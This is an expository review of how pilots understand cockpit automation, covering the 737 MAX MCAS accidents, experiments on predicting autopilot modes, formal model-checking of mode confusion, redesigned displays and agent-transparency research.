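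Later experiments have used more demanding measures. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie measured people's mental models separately from their confidence and trust, using videos of inspection robots that failed to finish a job. Explanations that included the robot's history raised trust and confidence, but helped people keep an accurate mental model only under certain conditions. Narayanan and Feigh's 2025 storm-relief experiment scored participants' decisions, and found that explaining the maps' faults in advance did not improve them.

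### A reason or a remedy

One objection to these explanations is that people in an emergency need to know what to do and can learn the reason later. A pilot whose aircraft is diving may have no use for an explanation. Pilots already train to respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose and adding power, whatever led to the stall. Barshi and colleagues add that fear reduces working memory, which makes it harder for a crew to reason through a complicated problem during an emergency.

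Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied on a similar idea. According to the NTSB, Boeing simulated the stabilizer movement that a faulty MCAS would cause and tested how pilots responded to it "regardless of underlying cause". The company assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and trim against it at once. If the movement continued, they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric trim with two cutout switches, so they would be able to stop MCAS without knowing about it.

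The simulations left out the other effects of a faulty sensor, such as the stick shaker and the warnings that speeds and altitudes disagreed. On the real flights, those effects suggested other remedies. The stick shaker warns of a stall, which pilots correct by lowering the nose, but MCAS was already forcing the nose down. The Lion Air captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, a reasonable choice given the warnings. One of its steps requires a stable, trimmed aircraft, which MCAS prevented. Three crews faced the fault, including the Lion Air crew who had flown the same aircraft the day before, and the NTSB found that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

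This suggests that a remedy is enough when it fits every likely cause, as it does with most stalls. When there are several possible remedies, the crew need to know a little about the cause to choose between them. The message "The trim motor is running without your command" would have ruled out most of the wrong checklists without mentioning angle of attack. The NTSB recommended similar tools, which would make failure indications clearer and direct pilots to the most urgent action. Such a tool would have to do part of the diagnosis, and could direct a crew to the wrong action if it misidentified the cause.

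Knowing the reason for a machine's behaviour doesn't guarantee that operators can correct it either. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 was the second MAX to crash, in March 2019, after the Lion Air accident had made MCAS public. Its crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling hard to hold it level. Flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. (The NTSB's account relies on the preliminary accident report.) The crew may well have understood the cause and known the remedy but been unable to carry it out.

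The Lion Air crew who flew the aircraft the day before the crash provide the best evidence for giving the remedy before the explanation. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta trimming by hand, without knowing what had caused the problem.

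Their flight also shows that a crew can remedy a problem without fully understanding it. In the aircraft's log, the captain reported the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light. He left out the runaway trim, the cutout switches and the stick shaker, which he took to be a result of the speed problem. KNKT attributes these omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the effects and the failures were related. The engineer in Jakarta worked from that entry and flushed the air-pressure lines that feed the speed and altitude instruments. The engineer then released the aircraft for its next flight, Lion Air 610, with the faulty sensor still in place.

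## "What will it do next?": predicting the machine's behaviour

The Lion Air crew who flew the faulty 737 MAX the day before it crashed couldn't explain why it kept trimming its nose down, but they could predict that it would. Predictions based on repetition work as long as conditions stay the same. Pilots also need to predict what the automation will do in situations they have only read about in a manual, or not come across at all.

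Predicting the machine's next mode is harder than reading its current one. The next mode may depend on an altitude that somebody dialled in several minutes ago, or on how close the speed is to a limit, as well as on the current mode. Sarter and Woods point out that more capable automation lengthens the delay between an entry and its visible effect. A pilot who types in the wrong descent speed during the cruise may see nothing unusual until the descent begins.

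Automation can also disengage without warning. Sherry and Donnelly (2019), in *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes*, count 16 combinations of vertical navigation, lateral navigation, autopilot and autothrottle, and note that no single display shows which combination is active. They describe American Airlines flight 903, which was slowing down to enter a holding pattern at 16,000 feet. The autothrottle had set the engines to idle when it disengaged without any action by the crew. The engines stayed at idle, and the aircraft slowed well below its minimum safe speed before the stick shaker alerted the crew. The pilots had wanted the aircraft to slow down, so the start of the problem would have looked normal.

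### Twenty pilots and a flight full of probes

Sarter and Woods designed a simulated flight to test how well pilots can predict the automation, basing it on the difficulties they had found in their survey and training observations. Twenty volunteer airline pilots flew it one at a time in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator with working instruments but no motion. The flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco took about 60 minutes. Fourteen of the pilots had flown glass cockpits for airlines, averaging about 1,000 hours, and the other six were finishing their training on the 737-300.

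An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and triggered failures. Some probes were events the pilot had to handle, such as losing the glideslope signal. Others were questions, which the researchers asked during quiet periods without stopping the simulation.

Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Just before take-off, the researchers asked them how they would abandon it at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the display shows "N1" while the autothrottle sets take-off thrust. At 64 knots, this changes to "THR HOLD", and from then on the pilot can reposition the throttles by hand. Below 64 knots, if the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it will push them forward again.

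Sixteen pilots said they would pull the throttles back, use reverse thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of the sixteen realised they had left it out. Two others weren't sure, and said they would hold the throttles back just in case. Only four pilots outside this group said in their first answer that they would disconnect the autothrottle, and one of them believed this was standard procedure but did not know what would happen if the autothrottle stayed connected. A memorised procedure would have protected that pilot even if the pilot couldn't predict what the machine would do, but only in the situation the procedure was written for.

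Several other probes also asked pilots to look ahead:

| What the pilots had to know | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| The two main annunciations during take-off, N1 and THR HOLD | 5 expected both, 12 expected one, 3 expected neither |
| The whole sequence of take-off annunciations | 1 predicted it |
| When go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, becomes available | 5 knew the height (2,000 feet), 8 knew only that it depended on height, 3 named the wrong trigger, 4 had no idea |
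| What happens if the climb is too steep in vertical speed mode | 9 knew, 11 did not |
| How to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

When the glideslope signal failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the indications had disappeared. About half knew that the aircraft would continue down at its current rate. Only 15% knew how the effects would differ below 1,500 feet, where the autopilots would disengage. (The published percentages for this probe fit 13 pilots better than 20, so some pilots may not have answered.)

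Sarter and Woods use the term inert knowledge for facts that people can recite but fail to apply when they need them. The three pilots who corrected themselves, for example, knew how the autothrottle behaves during take-off, but they connected this with a rejected take-off only after a prompt, which they would not have had in a real one. Sarter and Woods therefore want pilots to practise using what they know in realistic situations, and to keep doing so once they are experienced.

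Experience helped pilots with some questions but not all. All six pilots in training failed the question about climbing too steeply, compared with five of the fourteen experienced pilots. Five experienced pilots and three in training selected approach mode without first dialling in a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

After the experiment, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that many pilots overestimate their understanding, because those in the experiment had more trouble than earlier surveys would suggest. The comparison is loose, since the surveys covered the system in general and the experiment was designed to find weak points.

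The experiment was also small and covered one type of aircraft. Even if the volunteers had been a random sample of pilots, 16 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. Asking questions in flight tested the pilots' knowledge in context, but they described a rejected take-off instead of performing one. During a real rejected take-off, they might have felt the throttles move forward and reacted, or they might have been too busy to work out why the throttles had moved. Listing annunciations from memory is also harder than noticing a wrong one. The approach-mode result is more convincing in this respect, because those pilots acted on a wrong prediction.

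### Running two models together

An experiment can show that pilots make wrong predictions, but not whether the information in the cockpit was enough to make the right ones. In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a formal method for answering the second question. An analyst writes two models, each a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. The machine model describes how the automation behaves, and the user model describes how a person thinks it behaves, given their training and the displays.

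The analyst also specifies the task, which determines which differences the user must know about. A pilot with an assigned altitude must be able to tell a climb that will stop there from one that won't, but may not need to know exactly how the autopilot levels off. The user model can therefore be much simpler than the machine model.

The check starts both models in matching states, gives them the same events in every possible order and looks for three kinds of problem. In an error state, the models have reached states that differ in a way that matters for the task. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that is missing from the user model. In an augmenting state, the user model contains a change that the machine will not make.

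Answers to the approach-mode question illustrate blocking and augmenting states. Pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles takes the aircraft out of approach mode, so there is a blocking state for any pilot who doesn't know that. Six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would also work, so their models had an augmenting state. A user model is adequate for a task if the check finds no error, blocking or augmenting states.

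### An altitude capture, step by step

*Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (Rushby, 2001) applies a similar check to the autopilot of a widely used airliner, based on descriptions by Degani and colleagues. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a set rate. The climb stops at the dialled altitude if that is above the aircraft, and otherwise continues indefinitely. As the aircraft nears the dialled altitude, the autopilot switches to capture mode, which levels the aircraft off gently.

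Suppose an aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet and capture mode begins at 25,000. As it passes 26,000, the pilot dials in a new altitude. If the new altitude is 26,500 or 27,500 feet, the aircraft keeps climbing and levels off there. If it is 25,500, the aircraft descends and levels off there. A pilot who has seen this could reasonably conclude that an aircraft in capture mode always goes to the dialled altitude.

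But if the pilot dials 24,500, the aircraft climbs without limit. The autopilot has stored the altitude at which capture began, 25,000 feet, and will capture a new altitude only if it is above that. The table compares the machine with the pilot's simpler model:

| Current state | Event | Machine's next state | Next state in the pilot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing to a limit | Aircraft nears the dialled altitude | Capturing | Capturing |
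| Climbing to a limit | Pilot dials an altitude below the aircraft | Climbing without limit | Climbing without limit |
| Climbing without limit | Pilot dials an altitude above the aircraft | Climbing to a limit | Climbing to a limit |
| Capturing | Aircraft reaches the dialled altitude | Holding altitude | Holding altitude |
| Capturing | Pilot dials an altitude above the point where capture began | Capturing the new altitude | Capturing the new altitude |
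| Capturing | Pilot dials an altitude below the point where capture began | Climbing without limit | Capturing the new altitude |

The models differ in the last row, which leads to an error state. Rushby used the model checker Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a program that explores every sequence of events a model allows. He simplified altitude to eleven levels, and Murφ found the mismatch in a fraction of a second.

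A crew had met the same problem in 1989. They were climbing to 27,000 feet and had just left 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The aircraft was already in capture mode when the first officer dialled in the new altitude, and it kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. In the later questionnaire study of automation surprises, only about half of the pilots gave entirely acceptable explanations of a similar event.

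The training manual's description of this autopilot also fails the check, so training pilots from it would not be enough. According to the manual, dialling a new altitude during capture returns the aircraft to vertical speed mode, which implies that the aircraft will level off only at an altitude still ahead of it. A pilot who believed this and dialled 25,500 feet at 26,000 would expect the aircraft to climb without limit, but it would actually descend to 25,500.

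Rushby shows that no other user model that relies only on the cockpit displays can solve the problem. Two aircraft could pass 26,000 feet in capture mode with identical displays, even though capture began at 25,000 feet on one and at 25,700 on the other. If both pilots then dial 25,500, the first aircraft descends to that altitude and the second climbs without limit. Any rule that uses only the displayed information must give the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong for one. A pilot could in theory note the altitude each time capture begins, but Rushby considers this unrealistic for someone who is also flying the aircraft.

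The 1989 crew suggested programming the computer not to climb above the last assigned altitude after the pilot selects a lower one. Rushby thinks this would prevent the dangerous climb but still leave pilots without a simple, accurate model. He prefers a light that comes on whenever the aircraft will level off at the dialled altitude. Another option is to make the autopilot switch to level change mode when the pilot dials a new altitude during capture, since that mode always heads for the dialled altitude.

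### "Kill the capture"

Another altitude-capture surprise occurred in a NASA study of 22 airline crews flying DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain set a target altitude of 5,000 feet and armed altitude capture. Near that height, the autopilot entered capture mode and disarmed the capture setting, as its designers intended. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to climb faster. This cancelled capture mode, and with the setting disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb. Passing 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

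The captain's explanation was wrong, because capture had been armed until the autopilot began to carry it out. Nobody could have read a new mode name and reacted to it in a tenth of a second. To avoid the problem, the captain would have had to expect the change and know that turning the wheel would then cancel the capture.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, compared this behaviour with the plausible belief that once a pilot arms capture, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. Murφ found the mismatch in 0.24 seconds. The mismatch arises when the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot then selects vertical speed mode.

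Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the same flaw by manually examining a formal description of the autopilot. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft had levelled off. When Rushby checked this repair, Murφ found a new mismatch, because selecting altitude hold would now disarm capture while the pilot still believed it was armed. After he changed that, Murφ found another mismatch, because pressing the capture button again once capture mode had begun would disarm the setting but not stop the aircraft from levelling off. After one more change, Murφ explored all seven possible states and found no errors.

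Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event, labelled "whoops", that could reverse the pilot's belief about whether capture was armed. As expected, this produced many errors. He then added a light showing when capture was armed and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. With this change, the pilot's belief was correct after every action.

These results come from a small model that Rushby built to demonstrate the method, and he doesn't claim that it matches the real MD-88 autopilot. They are still good evidence that the method can help designers. Finding a known flaw is a weak test, but the check also revealed a problem in the proposed repair. Leveson and Palmer had warned that the repair might have side effects, but they had not reported this problem.

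### What the check can prove

A successful check proves that a particular user model is sufficient for a particular task on the machine as the analyst has described it. Unlike a simulator trial, it covers every sequence of events in the models, including ones that a test pilot might never try. But if the machine model leaves out an important detail, the proof may not apply to the real aircraft. A failed check can be a false alarm, because simplified models sometimes allow events that are physically impossible. An analyst can check for this by trying to reproduce the failure in a more detailed model or a simulator.

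The check doesn't show that any pilot actually holds the analyst's user model. A critic could object that almost any system will fail if the analyst invents a naive enough user. Rushby replies that he aims to find designs that make mistakes likely, not to describe how individual people think, and that analysts can get plausible models from training materials and human-factors specialists. He also cites work by Denis Javaux and Peter Polson suggesting that people's models concentrate on common cases, which would explain why a pilot might expect the aircraft to always capture the dialled altitude.

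That is a reasonable defence, but a failed check means less when the user model is a guess. The result about the stored capture altitude is stronger because it applies to every user model based on the displays. That design could pass only if we assume that pilots will memorise an altitude that nothing prompts them to remember.

Passing the check does not mean that pilots will remember the right model in time. Rushby acknowledges that his method doesn't cover problems with recall or heavy demands on attention. The three pilots who corrected themselves about the rejected take-off might have passed a formal check of what they knew, yet their first answers were wrong. The result for the forgetful pilot depends on the pilot looking at the light before every action, and pilots miss many changes on the displays they already have.

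### Extending the method

*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) tries to describe more precisely what an operator can know, using a logic in which two situations are indistinguishable if the operator has the same information available in both. The operator knows only what is true in every situation they cannot tell apart from the actual one. For example, if a car's brake-fluid light is off and works reliably, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level, but not whether it is leaking. In the altitude-capture example, the pilot doesn't know whether the aircraft will stop.

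Moses and Shamo require an operator's knowledge to be sound, meaning that what the operator knows and infers is true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always tell when the system is behaving in a way its specification forbids. They also limit how many inferences an operator can make at once, because a person under pressure cannot work through a long chain of reasoning. This makes the formal model of the operator more realistic, although the analyst still has to choose the limit. Moses and Shamo also assume that the operator notices and understands the displays.

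Simple checks also don't show how often a problem will occur. In *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, Bolton, Zheng and Kang therefore add probabilities of human error to the analysis. This could help designers decide which problem to fix first, if the probabilities are realistic. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combine model checking with simulation to look for automation surprises early in design. Simulation can represent an aircraft's continuous motion in more detail than eleven altitude levels allow, while model checking covers combinations of events that the simulation would miss.

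Analysts can also start from existing documents. In *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, Campos, Sousa and colleagues used an operations manual to model what each screen of an aerospace system displayed and how users moved between screens. Degani and Heymann have worked in the opposite direction, using a model of the machine to design an interface that gives users enough information to avoid confusing the machine's modes.

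Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024) applied formal models to the original 737 MAX trim system. They found that pulling back on the control column had an unpredictable effect. They also found that pushing the column forward always stopped the trim motor when it was trimming the nose up, but pulling back did not always stop it when it was trimming the nose down. Displaying MCAS's activity would not have removed this inconsistency.

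The analysis also found that the aircraft could go from safe to unsafe without any announcement. The original MCAS could activate any number of times. If the pilots did not fully counter each activation, the effects could add up until the pilots were no longer strong enough to hold the nose up. Boeing later limited MCAS to a single activation. Because the analysis came after both crashes, it shows that formal models can describe these flaws, but not that an analyst would have included the crucial details in a model beforehand.

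### Systems that learn

These methods require a description of how the machine moves from one state to another. Engineers can provide one for an autopilot because they wrote its rules. A neural network learns its behaviour from training, and its internal numbers usually have no labels such as "capturing" or "holding altitude".

Some checks are still possible if the network stops learning before it enters service. If engineers wrote the rules for switching it on, overriding it and handing control back to a person, they can check those rules in the usual way. They can also look for failures without describing the whole network. If a simulation shows that the same display and the same user action can lead to two results that differ in an important way, users cannot predict the outcome from the display. Finding no such case in many simulations would be weaker evidence, because the next simulation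 might contain one.

In 2017, a team that included David Dill, whose Stanford group had developed Murφ, proved several properties of experimental neural networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. The proofs concerned the advice the networks would give for specified ranges of inputs. To show that a person could predict that advice, researchers would also need a user model simple enough to learn and accurate enough for the task. Such a model may not exist for a complicated network.

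If a system keeps learning in service, a check applies only to the version that the analyst examined. Engineers could repeat the check after each update, or restrict what the system can change so that the properties they have proved remain true. Users would likewise need to learn what each update changed, unless updates left the behaviour they rely on alone. If an update changed when an autopilot began to capture an altitude, a pilot with an accurate model of the old version could wrongly predict what the new one would do.

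## Displays and dialogues that answer the questions

A formal check can establish that a cockpit displays enough information for a pilot to predict what the automation will do, but the pilot still has to find that information and put it together. On a Boeing 777, a pilot who wants to know whether anything is controlling the airspeed first reads the autothrottle's label on the FMA. If it reads HOLD or THR, the autothrottle isn't controlling the speed. The pilot then has to check whether the vertical mode controls it, and whether the autopilot is on to carry out that mode. The crew of Asiana flight 214 would have had to do all this on final approach. Several designers have tried to make displays that put more of this information together for the pilot.

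### Putting the behaviour into words

The smallest change is to reword the labels on the FMA. When a McDonnell Douglas MD-11 follows its stored vertical path, it uses 289 rules to choose targets and modes, but the FMA shows only how the aircraft is then controlling pitch and thrust. The labels PITCH and IDLE together mean that the aircraft is controlling its speed by raising or lowering its nose while the engines idle, but the same pair appears during more than three different behaviours.

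Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, describe two descent situations. In a "late descent", the aircraft has had to fly past the point where it should have started down, so it speeds up to return to its planned path quickly. In a "descent overspeed", the planned path is too steep, so the aircraft holds its speed until the path becomes shallower. A crew in a late descent has more reason to worry about missing the next altitude restriction, but on the existing flight mode annunciator (FMA) the two situations differ only in target speed.

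Feary and colleagues replaced the two control labels with a single phrase, such as LATE DESCENT. The phrase names the behaviour and hints at its purpose, so it also partly answers "why is it doing that?"

The researchers tested the new FMA with 27 MD-11 pilots, who flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. One group used the existing FMA. A second group used it after spending up to two hours the night before on computer-based training in how the vertical modes work. The third group had the same training and used the new FMA. The researchers stopped the simulator at eight points to ask what the aircraft was doing and what it would do after a given change. Pilots also had to set up the next FMA display on a template with sliding scales.

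| Average score | Existing FMA | Existing FMA and training | New FMA and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current behaviour | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Current situation overall | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Next altitude target | 64% | 79% | 96% |
| Next situation overall | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Setting up the next FMA display | 79% | 86% | 91% |

The new FMA helped pilots most in answering "what is it doing?" Its benefit for "what will it do next?" is less clear. Feary and colleagues give most weight to the template task, in which the group with the new FMA did significantly better than both other groups. But the groups were reproducing different displays, and pilots with the new FMA chose one phrase where the others chose two modes. The researchers counted that phrase twice to make the totals comparable, so some of the difference could come from the new FMA group having an easier task.

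The pilots with the new FMA had the least MD-11 experience, averaging 604 hours against 1,672 in the group with neither aid, so the comparison may understate the benefit. No group used the new FMA without the training, so it is unclear how well the phrases would work for a pilot who had never studied them. Most pilots who used the new FMA wanted it in their aircraft, though some were uncomfortable about losing the pitch and thrust labels.

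A less drastic idea is to keep the existing labels and draw a green border around each value that the automation is controlling. If the airspeed has no border, the automation is not controlling it.

### A side view of the flight

A descent path is hard to describe in words. Glass cockpits have a map that shows the route from above, but on many aircraft the planned vertical path appears only as a list of altitudes and speeds on the control display unit. Vakil (1996), in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, found that nearly 63% of pilots' incident reports about mode confusion concerned the vertical path or the speed. That share may be inflated, because controllers' radar measures altitude precisely and pilots who report a deviation can get amnesty.

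Vakil built a display to answer Wiener's three questions. It shows the aircraft from the side, with the programmed path as a solid magenta line and the altitude dialled into the mode control panel as a dashed one. A green line shows where the aircraft will go if nothing changes. Circles on the green line mark where the mode will change, green for changes in the programme and yellow for those the system will make to protect the aircraft. A strip along the top lists the current mode and the ones to come, and shows whether pitch or thrust will control the speed in each.

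Eight airline pilots tested the display in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Vakil flew and the pilots monitored, pressing a button to report anything that worried them. They also had to keep a moving bar centred, so they couldn't just stare at the instruments. Each pilot saw seven kinds of problem twice, once with the new display and once without, in scenarios set at different places and altitudes. A third of the scenarios contained no problem.

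| Problem | Effect of having the display | Confidence that the effect is real |
|---|---|---|
| Climb too steep for the aircraft to keep its speed | Pilots reported it 60.6 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Descent steep enough to make the aircraft go too fast | 40.3 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Glideslope transmitter failed | 17.2 seconds sooner | 80% |
| Tailwind pushed the aircraft off its planned descent | 4.7 seconds sooner | Not significant |
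| Change of mode stopped the aircraft levelling off | 45.8 feet less deviation | Not significant |
| Wrong altitude dialled | 117.1 feet more deviation | Not significant |
| Aircraft began to climb during the approach | 0.8 seconds later | Not significant |

The display clearly helped with two problems that it could predict and that pilots would otherwise have had to work out in their heads. Several pilots used it to tell the controller how far past the restriction they would reach the altitude. It made little difference where pilots already had a good source of information. When the aircraft failed to level off, they were watching the altitude scale, and they caught the wrong altitude by watching the other pilot's hand.

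The tailwind case is harder to explain, because the display could predict that problem too, yet only one pilot seemed to use the prediction. None of the eight mentioned the wind, with or without the display, so even those who saw what the aircraft would do next had apparently not worked out why. Across all the scenarios, the pilots' understanding was better with the display, at a confidence level of 90%.

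These figures come from a small sample of eight volunteers, who only monitored. The predictions also assumed that present conditions would continue, which is more likely over the next few miles than over the next forty. Vakil notes that pilots already cope with this weakness in the map arc that shows where they will reach a selected altitude. Boeing has since offered a side view on later 737s and made it standard on the 787, although it mainly shows the path and the terrain.

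### Showing what the pilot can select

Pilots also need to know which modes they can choose. In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, Hutchins describes a first officer who wanted to slow down near the end of a descent and pressed the speed button five times without effect. That button does nothing while certain vertical modes are on, and nothing in the cockpit indicates this. Hutchins had trained as a pilot and spent more than 300 hours observing airline crews in the cockpit. He concluded that the controls and displays needed to be redesigned together.

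He based his design on a rule that most pilots know from flying by hand. If pitch is controlling the speed, thrust stays at a set level, and if pitch is controlling the path, thrust has to control the speed. His touchscreen shows this with two kinds of icon, an aeroplane for pitch and an engine for thrust. An aeroplane next to the speed scale means pitch is controlling the speed, and one next to the altitude scale means pitch is controlling the path. An icon on the inner side of a scale means the target came from the flight computer, and one on the outer side means the pilot set it.

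Colour shows the status of each mode. Solid green means engaged, white means armed, and a blue outline means the pilot can select the mode by touching it. Modes that the pilot can't select don't appear, so the first officer would have had no speed button to press. An engaged icon turns amber when the system is about to change mode without a command. Altitude restrictions appear as goalposts on a side view and also turn amber if the aircraft is going to miss them.

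This design puts the state of the automation, the available choices and their consequences in one place. Nobody knows how well it works. Hutchins confirmed that the screen could represent all 102 relevant actions and display changes in a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, but this doesn't show that pilots would make fewer mistakes. He planned to compare it with the standard 747-400 controls, using airline pilots, but the simulators went out of service in autumn 1995 and the grant ended before they came back. He also acknowledged that the screen looked busy and that pilots might touch the wrong icon in turbulence.

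### Why cockpits keep the old displays

Airlines have sometimes dealt with a confusing mode by getting rid of it, while manufacturers have mostly left the interface unchanged. Hutchins reports that Southwest put metal covers over the vertical and lateral navigation buttons on its 737s, and that United left vertical navigation out of its classroom training because it was too complex to teach.

Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, argues that the obstacles to a new autopilot interface are economic, since researchers have understood the design flaws for more than three decades. The first obstacle is the common type rating. Pilots have to qualify separately for each type of airliner, but if regulators count a new model as the same type as an old one, pilots can move to it after much shorter training. A new interface could put that at risk. The second is certification, because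 regulators have already accepted the old interface and a manufacturer can't be sure they will accept a new one. The third is the cost of retraining pilots.

These reasons apply most strongly to new versions of existing aircraft. They are weaker for a completely new type, whose pilots need full training anyway, although an airline may still want it to feel familiar to crews from its other fleets.

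Mumaw also says that a handful of redesigns have removed or reduced confusion. Feary's and Vakil's results support the claim that redesigns reduced confusion for some tasks, but not that they removed it.

His "plan B" is to leave the certified controls and displays alone and add a small "interpreter" display, which airlines could fit to aircraft already in service. A simple graphic shows what the automation is actually doing, and is meant to answer two of Wiener's questions: "What's it doing now? What will it do next?" It isn't meant to answer the third, "why?" Leaving out that question may be sensible for a small screen, but Vakil's tailwind scenario shows how pilots can see a change coming and miss its cause.

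Mumaw describes the evaluation of the interpreter as initial work. He also took part in a simulator study at NASA's Langley Research Center, reported in *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2020). The study compared a flight deck modelled on the Boeing 787 with two new displays. One, called "Automation Does What?", showed the aircraft's future path. The other showed which automatic functions were on, information that the crew of American Airlines flight 903 lacked when their autothrottle disengaged.

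An add-on display takes up space in a crowded cockpit and gives pilots one more place to look. If its prediction is wrong, the crew will have two conflicting displays and need to know which one to trust.

### Levels of transparency

Cockpit designers mostly started from particular confusions. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory began with a general account of what an operator needs to know, which they set out in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Transparency is the degree to which a system lets its operator see its state, reasons, plans and uncertainty. Their model has three levels, adapted from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

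| Level | What the system discloses | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, plans and proposed actions | What is it doing? |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints it considered | Why is it doing that? |
| 3 | The outcomes it expects, their likelihood and its uncertainty | What will happen next? |

The levels closely match Wiener's questions, but "what will it do next?" spans two of them. The system's next action is part of its plan, which is at level 1, while the result of that action is at level 3. A pilot can know that the autopilot is about to begin a descent without knowing that it will miss an altitude restriction on the way down. Vakil's display covered both levels, with circles for mode changes and a line for the path.

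The best-known test of the model is an experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on military missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. The display gave only level 1 information in one block, added the agent's reasoning in another, and also added projected outcomes and uncertainty in the third. The agent's recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions.

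As transparency increased, people more often made correct decisions about the agent's advice, and they trusted the agent more. Their workload and response times didn't increase, although earlier research had found that transparency raised both.

The agent in this experiment erred because it lacked information that the participants had, such as the commander's intentions or recent intelligence. Seeing its reasoning helped them notice what it had left out. This situation is common, and it resembles Wray and colleagues' imagined disagreement over the unknown aircraft. A pilot whose aircraft relies on a faulty sensor is in a different position, because the pilot may have no better information to compare with the system's reasoning.

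A systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload. This included studies where people responded to a system's proposals, as they did in Mercado's task. An autopilot doesn't usually propose a mode change and wait for an answer, so the results may not carry over to current cockpits.

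### Designs that let the operator reply

All these displays send information in one direction. Airlines teach human crews a stricter standard through crew resource management, a set of teamwork skills. Shively, Lachter and colleagues explain in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* that one common model, like Clark and Brennan's, counts a message as communicated only once feedback has come back. A crew member with important information keeps trying, by different means if necessary, until it is clear that the message has arrived. The HOLD announcement on flight 214 timed out whether or not anyone had seen it.

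Crews also learn a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor". The pilot who is about to act says so, for example "I intend to turn right". A colleague confirms that this fits the plan, and both watch the result. The routine catches errors before the action, whereas a mode annunciation appears only afterwards.

Shively and colleagues, most of them at NASA's Ames Research Center, want to bring such habits into what they call human-autonomy teaming. Two of its main features are two-way communication and working agreements, which set out in advance who will do what and under which conditions. An autopilot designed this way might announce that it was about to leave vertical speed mode and let the pilot choose a different remedy. A working agreement would cover emergencies when there was no time to ask.

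NASA researchers built some of these features into a ground station for dispatchers who follow many flights at once. When a flight has to divert, software recommends airports and shows how each one scores on factors such as weather. The dispatcher can see how the software reached its recommendation, change the importance of each factor and ask for a new list. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues compared the station with and without these features in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. Participants preferred having the features and said they reduced workload, but these opinions don't show that participants chose better airports with them.

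Coactive design offers a way to decide which exchanges a system needs to support. Matthew Johnson and colleagues, including Bradshaw and Feltovich from the work on joint activity, presented it in *Coactive Design* (2014). Two of its three requirements, predictability and directability, also appear in the joint activity work. The third, observability, means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. Observability corresponds to "what is it doing?" and predictability to "what will it do next?", but no separate requirement corresponds to "why?" Directability covers what an operator may want to do with the answers.

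Designers using the method go through a job step by step, asking who could do each step alone, how reliably, and who could help. Suppose a robot has to pick up a hose. If its vision finds the hose most of the time, a person could improve the result by checking it. For that, the robot has to display where it thinks the hose is (observability), show how it is going to reach for it (predictability) and accept a correction (directability). If nobody could help with a step, these features would add nothing there. The designers therefore choose what to display based on the work rather than on what the software records.

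Johnson's team used this approach in the 2013 virtual round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition for disaster-response robots, and came first. The win shows that the approach can produce a good system, but the teams differed in many other ways.

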